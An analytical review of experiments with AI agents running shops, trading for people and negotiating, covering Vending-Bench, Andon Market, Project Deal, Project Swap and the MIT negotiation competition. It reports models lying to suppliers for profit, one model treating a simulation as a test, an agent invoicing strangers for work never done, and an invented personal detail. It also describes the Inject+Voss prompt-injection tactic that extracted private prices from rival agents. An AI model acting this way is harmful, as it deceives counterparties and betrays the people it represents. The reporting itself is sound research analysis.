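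Andon Labs tells the models that it will judge them only on their bank balance, so this behaviour follows the wording of their instructions. A competent manager would assume that the owner also wanted an honest business. Lying was not necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra came first and never lied. But honesty did not guarantee a good result. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but was worse at making money.

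A bank balance is easy for a program to check, so developers could train models on simulated shops, as Anthropic suggested after phase one. The results do not show whether they have, but they do show that a model may treat a simulation as a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th on the benchmark. The model recalled details of the benchmark from a published paper and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its suspicion made it run the shop timidly, though this suspicion was partly justified because Andon Labs does program suppliers to cheat and fail.

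### Real shops and real employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and managed two human employees. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

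Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Rent over that time came to $30,000, and the founders chose the premises, so the loss is an imperfect measure of Luna's judgement. Its treatment of staff is better evidence. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and excused all 27 late arrivals with messages such as "no worries". It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel.

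Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna eventually dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that, until someone reminded it, Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Claudius had gone back to its discounts in much the same way, since a written procedure only helps if the agent looks it up at the right moment.

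Luna's leniency can't be fairly compared with the hard dealing in the simulations, because the models and mandates were different. Luna may be more lenient partly because it talks every day with the people it works with, while the simulated shopkeepers only exchange emails with suppliers and customers.

Businesses that agents start themselves have done no better so far. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a test of its own design, the company Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One had invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done, and another had sent mass emails to job seekers. Most of the agents chose to be inactive for most of the time.

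Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, lists 15 businesses that models invented and ran in the real world, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. All 15 had lost money, and together they had made 12 sales. According to SnipVote's AI-written summary, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), each business had $1,000 and had run for 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's five made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 on average. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and an agent that spends almost nothing will look prudent over so short a time whether or not its idea is good.

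## Trading for other people: Project Deal and Project Swap

In Project Vend, the agent worked for one company that wanted a profit. An agent that trades for a private person first has to find out what that person owns, wants and would pay, and it may have only a few minutes to ask. Anthropic has run two experiments in which agents traded for its own employees. In Project Deal, Claude models sold the employees' belongings and spent their money, and in Project Swap, the models swapped books for them.

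### One office, four markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into their agent's system prompt. One participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and another told his agent to start with very low offers. A third, Rowan, asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

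The agents then met in a Slack channel. A program called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, with no fixed procedure for offers. Each participant had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

Once trading began, nobody could intervene, and the agents did not consult the people they represented during a negotiation or ask them to approve a deal. Anthropic says people should not deploy agents this way in the real world, and it has since begun work on norms for when an agent should consult its user, according to the French technology site Clubic.

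Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and interviews. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants would carry out the deals from only one market, which was all-Opus. They did not learn which one it was, or how the markets differed, until they had completed a survey.

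Someone with desirable things to sell will probably do well with any agent. Because models were assigned at random, many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each model.

In the real market, the agents had more than 500 listed items to trade and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in the goods and handed them over. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

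### What the stronger model gained

Opus did better than Haiku on most objective measures. The p-value in this table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when each model sold the same item | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
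| Effect on the price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Effect on the price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The last two rows come from an analysis of all 782 deals in the four markets, which estimates the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model together. Leaving out a term for differences between the markets, it amounts to

price = usual price of the item + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

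Here S is 1 if the seller's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku, and B is defined the same way for the buyer's agent. Compared with a sale where both agents run on Haiku, the price is $2.68 higher when Opus sells to Haiku and $2.45 lower when Haiku sells to Opus. When both agents run on Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, and the price is 23 cents higher.

The median item cost $12, so these are not trivial amounts. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having the weaker model would cost someone about $14 over the week.

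Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That gap is more than twice what the formula predicts, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items. The formula avoids this problem by comparing prices for the same item. It may still overstate Opus's bargaining skill, since the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

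A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without adding to the surplus. Extra deals could add to it, but only if they don't replace deals that other people would have made. The real market, where Opus represented everyone, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of the other three. So some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may have replaced deals that Haiku users would have made.

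One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. In the published negotiation that ended at $65, the seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. The opening price can also matter. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer negotiate the price down to $35.

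Opus also had weaknesses. In the $65 bike deal, the buyer Rowan's cowboy agent had opened by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend and that a bike was its last hope. Few human buyers would tell every seller in the market how much they could pay and how badly they wanted the item.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but Anthropic found no clear benefit. It had Claude read the interviews and identify these participants, then compared their results with everyone else's. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for those prices, the advantage was about $1, which could be due to chance (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than the others, which could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.778). Aggressive instructions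 had no reliable effect on whether an item sold.

The evidence on aggressive instructions is weaker than the comparison of models. A participant could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, but each gave only one set of instructions. Anthropic therefore had to measure the effect of instructions by comparing different people, who also differed in other ways. The p-value for buyers implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from paying about $3 less to paying about $4 more. Opus saved its buyers $2.45, which is within that range, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as the better model did, and the experiment might not have detected it. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

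The agents could follow instructions about style. Rowan's agent, for example, played a cowboy and offered a toy dog for sale while gazing wistfully at the sunset. A model can check its own text to see whether it sounds like a cowboy. But to bargain hard, it has to judge at each step whether the other side would really walk away, and an instruction to be tough contains no information about that. This may be why the aggressive instructions achieved so little.

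The numbers in the interviews seem to have mattered more than the tone. Almost all of the aggressive sellers' $6 advantage came from their higher asking prices, although people who asked for more may also have owned better things.

### How little the participants noticed

After trading ended, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. It asked them to rate individual deals and rank the four sets of results from best to worst. The participants still did not know which model had represented them in which market.

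The fairness scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. On another seven-point scale, people were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

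Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not seem to notice. This is a reasonable reading, but the survey was too small to establish it. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. In a larger group, the share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the survey may have missed a real preference. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because the average can stay near 4 if deals favouring one party balance deals favouring the other.

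The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results were not necessarily mistaken either, because they were ranking what they had bought and sold as well as the prices. Someone could sensibly prefer paying $3 too much for a book she wanted over getting a bargain on one she didn't.

Even so, the participants could notice a difference more easily than most users could, because they were able to compare four results for the same belongings. Someone who sends an agent into an ordinary market sees only one result.

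### Judging a deal by its outcome

Suppose the owner of the folding bike sees only that her agent sold it for $38. She can check that this meets the minimum she set, but she can't see that the same buyer would have paid $65. If both agents kept to their limits, the seller's reservation price was at most $38 and the buyer's was at least $65, so the bargaining zone was at least $27 wide. Either price would pass a check against the mandate.

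The furniture workshop's rush order for hinges poses the same problem with larger sums. An agent that settles at £4,800 has kept to the owner's £5,000 limit and can report saving her £200. She can't tell from that outcome whether a better agent could have settled at £4,300.

A user also can't learn much about an agent from a single deal. Opus and Haiku both sold the same 44 items in the two mixed markets, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. The published p-value implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items, so Haiku probably got the better price for many of them. A user would need dozens of comparable sales to recognise the weaker agent by its prices. Anthropic could do it because it had put the same belongings on sale in several markets at once.

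The owner would learn more by reading the whole negotiation. She would see, for example, that Haiku had opened at $40 for the ruby and then lowered its price. But few people will have time to read everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents.

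The owner could ask the agent whether it got a good price, but she may just adopt its view. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* covers an experiment in which analysts did this in 86% of their choices. To judge the price herself, she needs something to compare it with, such as the offers the agent turned down or recent prices for similar bikes.

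### The second snowboard and the invented house move

Other mistakes are obvious from the outcome, at least to the principal. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard, and when he came to collect it, he found it was identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how well the agent had guessed his taste. The agent apparently didn't know he already had this board, and a human assistant with the same notes might well have bought it too.

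The agent ran on Opus, so a weaker model doesn't explain the purchase. If the agent had asked for approval, the participant would have stopped the purchase, because he knew what he owned. Asking for approval would have done little to help the bike's owner, who didn't know what the buyer would pay.

The missing information only partly excuses Claude, though, because Claude had also conducted the interview and could have simply asked the man what he already had. A good personal shopper who hears that a client likes snowboarding would probably ask about his equipment before buying anything. The interview lasted less than ten minutes, so choosing which questions to ask also took judgement.

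The invented house move is a different kind of mistake. One employee's agent had offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent was interested. After a gap in the conversation, the second agent said it had been busy moving into a new place, and mentioned a chair there that started conversations. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online and had lost track of its role as someone's agent. Claudius did something similar in Project Vend when it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer.

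More facts about the principal would not have helped here, because the agent didn't need an excuse and could have left out any detail it didn't know to be true. Checking the outcome would not have revealed the made-up detail either, because the agents agreed on the outing and the people and the dog enjoyed their day together as planned. The made-up detail did no harm in this case, but a false statement about a house move could cause trouble if an agent made it while arranging its principal's insurance.

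### Ranking books after a five-minute chat

The prices in Project Deal showed how well the agents bargained, but not how well they understood what their principals wanted. Anthropic measured that understanding more directly in a follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Clubic) each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person's Claude agent then promoted the book on an open trading floor, where it haggled and made deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

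Participants also ranked ten books according to their interests, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. Ten books form 45 pairs. The Claude agents put 61% of these pairs (27 to 28) in the same order as the person they represented, compared with the half (22 to 23) expected from random ranking.

Statisticians often express such results as Kendall's tau, written τ:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

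τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. For the book agents, it is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22.

Anthropic calls the 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents learned something about their principals' tastes, but their accuracy was much closer to chance than to perfect. An agent choosing between two books like those in the test would pick the one its principal liked less about four times in ten.

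Human performance would be a useful comparison. A bookseller might do no better after the same five-minute chat. People might also rank the same ten books differently a month later, in which case even a perfect agent could not reach 100%. The measure also gives every pair equal weight. Putting someone's two favourite books in the wrong order counts as one error, the same as for their two least favourite, although a mistake at the top of the list is more likely to affect which book the person takes home.

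### Good trading with poor information

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the distinction. Suppose people rate the books they take home out of ten. If someone who knew everyone's true tastes distributed the books as well as possible, the average rating might be 8. If that person knew only what the agents believed about people's tastes, the average might be 6. If the agents' own trades then lead to an average of 5.5, missing information accounts for 2 points of the shortfall and imperfect trading for half a point. Better bargaining could recover the half point, but recovering the other 2 would require better knowledge of the participants.

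This is some of the clearest support for the missing-information explanation, and it fits the snowboard purchase. It also suggests a different remedy than the prices in Project Deal might. A stronger negotiator can get more of what it thinks its principal wants, but haggling can't correct a mistaken belief about what the principal wants.

However, the agents relied on a chat that Claude had conducted, and a better interviewer might have learned more in the same five minutes. The 61% therefore reflects the limits of a short conversation, the quality of Claude's questions and its ability to draw conclusions from the answers. To separate these, researchers could ask people to rank the books using the same transcripts, or have skilled human interviewers question the participants and see whether Claude ranks the books better with their notes. If it does, a skilled interviewer could have obtained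 at least some of the missing information.

### Changing the model and the instructions

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This addresses a weakness of Project Deal, where participants chose their own instructions and those who chose aggressive ones also set higher prices.

Clubic reports that half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions clearly changed their behaviour, but they had little effect on the average result. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku. Clubic concludes that users gain more from choosing a powerful model than from refining their instructions.

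That conclusion is too broad. The experiment compared the effect of one pair of instructions with that of one pair of models, and Opus and Haiku are far apart in Anthropic's range. Two models of similar strength would probably have differed less. Instructions can also give an agent facts as well as set its tone. Telling the agent "I already own this snowboard" would have prevented a bad purchase that a stronger model might still have made. If missing information is the main limit, users may gain more by telling their agents what they want than by telling them how tough to be.

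The scores also come from Claude's ranking of the books, not the participants' own, so a high score means that an agent got a book it predicted its principal would like. Suppose that in 100 cases Opus gets a book the agent ranks above the one Haiku would have got. At 61% agreement, the principal would prefer Opus's book in about 61 cases and Haiku's in the other 39, a net gain of only 22. This assumes that the agents judge the books on the trading floor about as well as the ten in the test. A stronger model may therefore benefit the participants much less than its advantage in the scores suggests.

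### Friendly traders and small stakes

The participants in both experiments worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Those in Project Deal had volunteered, and Anthropic joked that they might be unusually willing to let AI run part of their lives. They traded with colleagues and spent money Anthropic had given them, $100 each. A person who overpays $3 for a colleague's ruby has less reason to examine the deal than someone selling a car to a stranger.

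The agents were also unusually friendly. Mikaela, another participant, had told her agent to buy a gift for itself for less than $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another company might not have shown such kinship, and a professional seller would have had more reason to exploit the buyer's enthusiasm. Anthropic says it did not make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that businesses may give their agents very different incentives.

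Anthropic was studying its own models and charges more for the stronger ones, so a finding that stronger models get better deals suits it commercially. However, it published the invented house move and the results that were not statistically significant, and it chose the models at random, which makes the price differences more credible. Only independent experiments with several developers' models could show whether the pattern holds more widely.

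Some researchers at Google DeepMind share Anthropic's concern about unequal agents. Their paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), warns that markets in which agents trade with little human oversight could worsen inequality, and discusses auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In Project Deal, the price advantage nearly disappeared when both sides had Opus, so equal access to good models might remove much of this particular problem. Without it, people with weaker agents could keep paying a little more and receiving a little less, even though each deal looked acceptable to them.

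## Warm and forceful negotiators: the MIT competition

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear benefit in Project Deal, but only 69 people took part. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study of bargaining style, run as a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Friendly agents did better overall than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals.

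### How the competition worked

The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries and included students, academics and practitioners. Each wrote a prompt that had to work in negotiations they had not seen, and they could practise on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. Participants then learned how their agents had done and revised their prompts. In the final round, each of 197 agents met every other agent twice, once in each role, in each of three exercises: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

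The chair sale was only about price, so whatever one side gained, the other lost. The contracts covered several issues, and both sides could gain points if each gave way on the issues that mattered less to it. The researchers measured the value each agent claimed for itself and, in the contracts, the value the two sides created together. They also counted the turns in each negotiation and had each agent rate how satisfied it was.

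An agent's rating is only a stand-in for a person's satisfaction. To test this stand-in, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts of earlier negotiations and estimate how 228 human negotiators had rated the experience. The estimates correlated with the real ratings at 0.58, accounting for about a third of the variation.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave each prompt separate scores from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own interests, including tactics such as setting an anchor. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts and mostly agreed with the model.

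A prompt can score high on both warmth and dominance. *Therapist 2.0*, which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, instructed its agent to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. *The Art of the Deal*, which scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, instructed its agent to lie and bully. According to a press release from MIT's business school, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. *Therapist 2.0* did well on deals, value and satisfaction.

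### What each style achieved

Warm agents reached more deals in every type of negotiation. For the chair sale, the estimates in the appendix to the paper imply roughly

P(deal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.197 + 0.008 × W))

where W is the prompt's warmth. An agent with a warmth of 25 therefore reaches a deal about 60% of the time, and one with a warmth of 75 about 69% of the time.

For the contracts, the same appendix gives these effects of adding 50 points of warmth or dominance:

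| | 50 more points of warmth | 50 more points of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +130 | no reliable change |
| Both sides' points together, all negotiations | +274 | no reliable change |
| Other side's satisfaction, all negotiations | +0.3 | no reliable change |
| Agent's own points, deals only | −30 | +21 |
| Both sides' points together, deals only | no reliable change | −6 |
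| Other side's satisfaction, deals only | no reliable change | no reliable change |

An agent whose prompt scored zero on both scales would earn about 1,200 points on average, or 1,800 when it reached a deal. Adding 50 points of warmth raised its overall average by about a tenth but lowered its score in completed deals by less than 2%. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in each of these scores. This is not surprising, since a single result also depends on the opponent, the role and the rest of the prompt, but it makes warmth and dominance poor guides to how any one negotiation will end.

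The satisfaction ratings help to explain how warmth worked. Across all negotiations, warm agents got higher ratings from the other side than less warm agents did, but the difference nearly disappeared among negotiations that ended in a deal. Once there was a deal, the pleasantness of the talks seems to have had little effect on the ratings.

The evidence on dominance is less clear. In the main analysis, dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiations. In the appendix, which covers a slightly different number of negotiations, 50 more points of dominance are worth about $2.50 in the chair sale, but this could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that dominance makes talks more likely to fail. Their evidence is mostly indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. The appendix estimates show almost no direct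 effect of dominance on the chance of a deal.

### More deals on worse terms

An agent's average gain per negotiation is its chance of reaching a deal multiplied by its average gain per deal. Suppose the furniture workshop's agent approaches 100 suppliers, and the owner counts her saving on each deal as the difference between the price and the most she would have paid. A forceful agent makes 60 deals that save £700 each, or £42,000 in total. A warm agent saves less per deal, £600 on average, but makes 75 deals, so it saves the owner £45,000 in total.

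The warm agent might have conceded an extra £100 in every deal. Or it might have saved £700 with each of the same 60 suppliers and £200 with each of 15 stubborn ones whom the forceful agent lost, which also averages £600. In that case its warmth cost the owner nothing. We can't tell these possibilities apart from the MIT figures for completed deals, so the 30 points that warm agents lost don't necessarily mean that being friendly made them concede more.

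As in Project Deal, people wrote their own instructions, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in more than warmth. At least one cold entry, *Loser*, was not a serious attempt at toughness, since it told its agent to be the worst negotiator possible.

### A style fixed in advance

Participants in the competition made the main decisions about their agents' style. The organisers began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all of its behaviour from the participant's advice. In pilot tests, this made agents follow their prompts more closely. It was a sensible way to compare prompts, but the results offer little evidence of how well a model would decide for itself how hard to press.

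People were not clearly good at choosing how warm or dominant to make their agents either. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT Sloan, Walsh reports that many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best. After the preliminary results came in, the 157 people who entered both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant prompts on average, although warmth had more consistent benefits than dominance.

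A tournament like this rewards the style that works best on average, which may not be the best style against a particular opponent. Suppose half of the workshop's suppliers have full order books and half badly need cash. A warm agent gains an average of £400 from the busy suppliers and £500 from the others. A forceful agent gains an average of only £100 from the busy suppliers, because most of them break off the talks, but £900 from the others. The forceful agent wins, averaging £500 per supplier to the warm agent's £450. An agent that could tell the suppliers apart would be warm to the first group and forceful to the second, and would average £650. A ranking of fixed styles would not show that this judgement is worth £150 more per supplier than always being forceful.

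Some participants wrote prompts with instructions that depended on what the other side did. *Mr. Nice Guy*, for instance, had one set for when the opponent had already made an offer and another for when it had not. But a person had worked out these rules beforehand, and the agent only had to recognise which set applied.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep talking even if the other treats it badly. That could lead an agent to be harsh with a supplier in trouble. But all the MIT negotiations were single encounters, so no agent had to deal again with an opponent it had treated badly, whereas the workshop will probably need more hinges from its supplier in the spring.

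### Varying an agent's manner on purpose

An experiment could avoid some of these problems by changing only an agent's manner. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance at chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and having it negotiate with opponents set to every other combination. Researchers would also vary whether the talks are only about price and how much power each side has. Any difference in the results would then come from the change in manner, not from a more careful prompt.

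Vaccaro and Curhan report no results of their own, but the experiments with people that they review suggest that no single style will be best. In one, warmth was counterproductive in bargaining over price. In another, people who displayed positive emotion closed more deals and gained more concessions. In a third, anger won concessions, but only from people with poor alternatives. Timing also seems to matter, since negotiators who shifted from positive to negative emotion got larger concessions than those who were negative throughout.

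The method relies on agents being steadier than people, who tend to change their behaviour when they are tired or an opponent is hostile. An agent can stay warm throughout, which is useful in an experiment but could hurt the workshop owner if her agent remained friendly and flexible while a supplier took advantage of it. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest testing agents that start warm and become dominant later. The researcher would still choose when the agent switches, and choosing that moment well is part of negotiating well.

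They also warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same settings may produce different behaviour in different models. The best settings for one agent may therefore be wrong for its successor.

### Tactics that work on agents

The overall winner, *NegoMate*, succeeded largely through preparation. Its prompt told the agent to prepare for each negotiation by reasoning in writing about its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities, and to hide these notes from its opponent. The agent earned the most points in the contracts and the second-highest satisfaction ratings from other agents. Human negotiators have long received the same advice, but few could follow it thoroughly before each of almost 400 negotiations. Many current models reason before they answer without being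 told to, so a prompt like this may offer less of an advantage now.

Another entry, *Inject+Voss*, was among the best at claiming value because it tricked its opponents into revealing private information about the offers they would accept. It exploited the tendency of language models to follow instructions in the text they receive, even instructions from the other side. A human supplier would probably recognise the trick and refuse. A ranking based only on value claimed would therefore have greatly overstated how well *Inject+Voss* was likely to negotiate with people. It ranked in the bottom 12% of agents on satisfaction.

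The agents that fell for the trick also showed poor judgement. An experienced negotiator would not tell the other side her worst acceptable price just because a message asked for it. But the organisers had told these agents to forget everything they knew about negotiation, which may have made them easier to fool.

### How agents respond to a partner

To adapt to a counterpart, an agent has to notice what the other side does and respond to it. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game without conversation. Players choose one of nine locations, where more distant locations offer larger rewards but carry a greater risk of being caught by a predator. They first play alone and then in pairs. Each pair ends up midway between its members' choices and shares the result equally, so a cautious player and a bold one have to compromise.

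The researchers gave 800 agents cautious, neutral or bold personalities and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. All the agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In both groups, cautious players became bolder when paired and bold players became more cautious. Among the people, the bold players changed more, while among the agents the cautious ones did.

People and agents reached these compromises differently. People adjusted their choices more when they were further from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just moved towards them. The agents' response to distance was about a fifth as strong, and they showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. The estimated weight that players gave to their partner's results averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and it was zero or less for 42% of the agents.

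This did not hurt the agents' results in the game. Their average reward per round rose from 12.3 when they played alone to 14.7 in pairs, while people's rose from 11.4 to 12.8. But in a negotiation, a concession often shows what the other side cares about and encourages a concession in return. An agent that takes little notice of its counterpart's last move could reach a reasonable compromise and still miss that information.

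A lack of information is an unlikely explanation, since the agents learned enough about their partners to move towards them. The assigned personalities may partly explain the result. Okada and colleagues point out that they may have made the agents more rigid than people, and the instructions in the MIT competition could have had a similar effect. The study by Okada and colleagues also covers only one model, and no agent had a human partner.

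Vaccaro and Curhan describe a similar pattern in a study of bargaining games by Qian and colleagues. Groups of people and groups of models created about the same surplus. But the models made cautious proposals that the other players usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

### Persuading people is a different skill

Other evidence shows that models can be very good at influencing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had picked the topics and had about eight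 hours of paid preparation. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

Much of the models' advantage came from how much information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers later gave 43 of the debaters eight more hours of coaching and limited a model to replies of human length and speed. The model and the coached debaters then did equally well. Matching elite debaters under the same limits is impressive, but the experiments don't show that the models understood their listeners better than the debaters did.

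These results count against the idea that models fail at negotiation because they can't influence people. They don't show that models can judge when, or whether, to use this ability, because Hackenburg and colleagues chose whom the model talked to, which side it argued for and what strategy it used. They picked a strategy that earlier research had found most effective. The score depended only on how far people's ratings moved, so a model got no credit for leaving someone alone because they had good reasons to disagree.

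Suppose the workshop's agent writes to the supplier whose warehouse has flooded, and argues so well that the supplier promises hinges by Friday. The letter is a success by the standard of the persuasion experiments, but the supplier can't keep the promise, and the workshop may now take on orders it can't fill. Before arguing for a date, a good negotiator would have asked what had happened. To test a model for this kind of judgement, researchers would have to include conversations in which it ought to stop arguing, and people would first have to agree which ones those are.

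## Bargaining over supply contracts

To judge whether an agent pressed too hard or too little, we need some idea of the best result it could have got. Nobody knows that result for most real negotiations, but economists can calculate it for a simplified supply contract. Liang and Xu (2026) used such a calculation in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* to assess nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between agents.

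### What only the buyer knows

In their exercise, a shop buys a product from a manufacturer and resells it at $60 a unit. Each unit costs the manufacturer $30 to make, and both sides know both figures. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller thinks the two are equally likely and has no secrets of its own. The agents take turns to propose a quantity q and a total payment T, and can add messages. If they reach no agreement within ten rounds, both get nothing. Otherwise their profits are

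buyer's profit = 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller's profit = T − 30 × q

Here D is the number of units customers turn out to want. E[min(D, q)] is the number the shop sells on average, since it can't sell more than it ordered or more than customers want.

At these prices, the best order equals average demand. A high-demand shop that orders 80 units sells about 76 on average and takes in about $4,561. The units cost $2,400 to make, so the surplus is $2,161, and a payment of $3,480 splits it almost equally. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is only $961. A high-demand shop has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the seller may then accept a lower payment.

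Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. In equilibrium, the two sides agree in the first round if the buyer opens. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the first offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

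In this game, each side has a discount factor that reduces its profit the longer bargaining lasts. A factor of 0.9 cuts profit by 10% with every extra round. Liang and Xu gave the agents all the figures except the buyer's demand, which only the buyer received. They told the agents never to accept a loss but gave no advice on strategy.

### What the stronger models did better

In the main test, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu grouped the results by the models' rank within each company's range:

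| | Strongest models | Middle models | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
| Share of possible surplus realised, ignoring delay | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Share realised after the cost of delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| Contracts that lost money for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |

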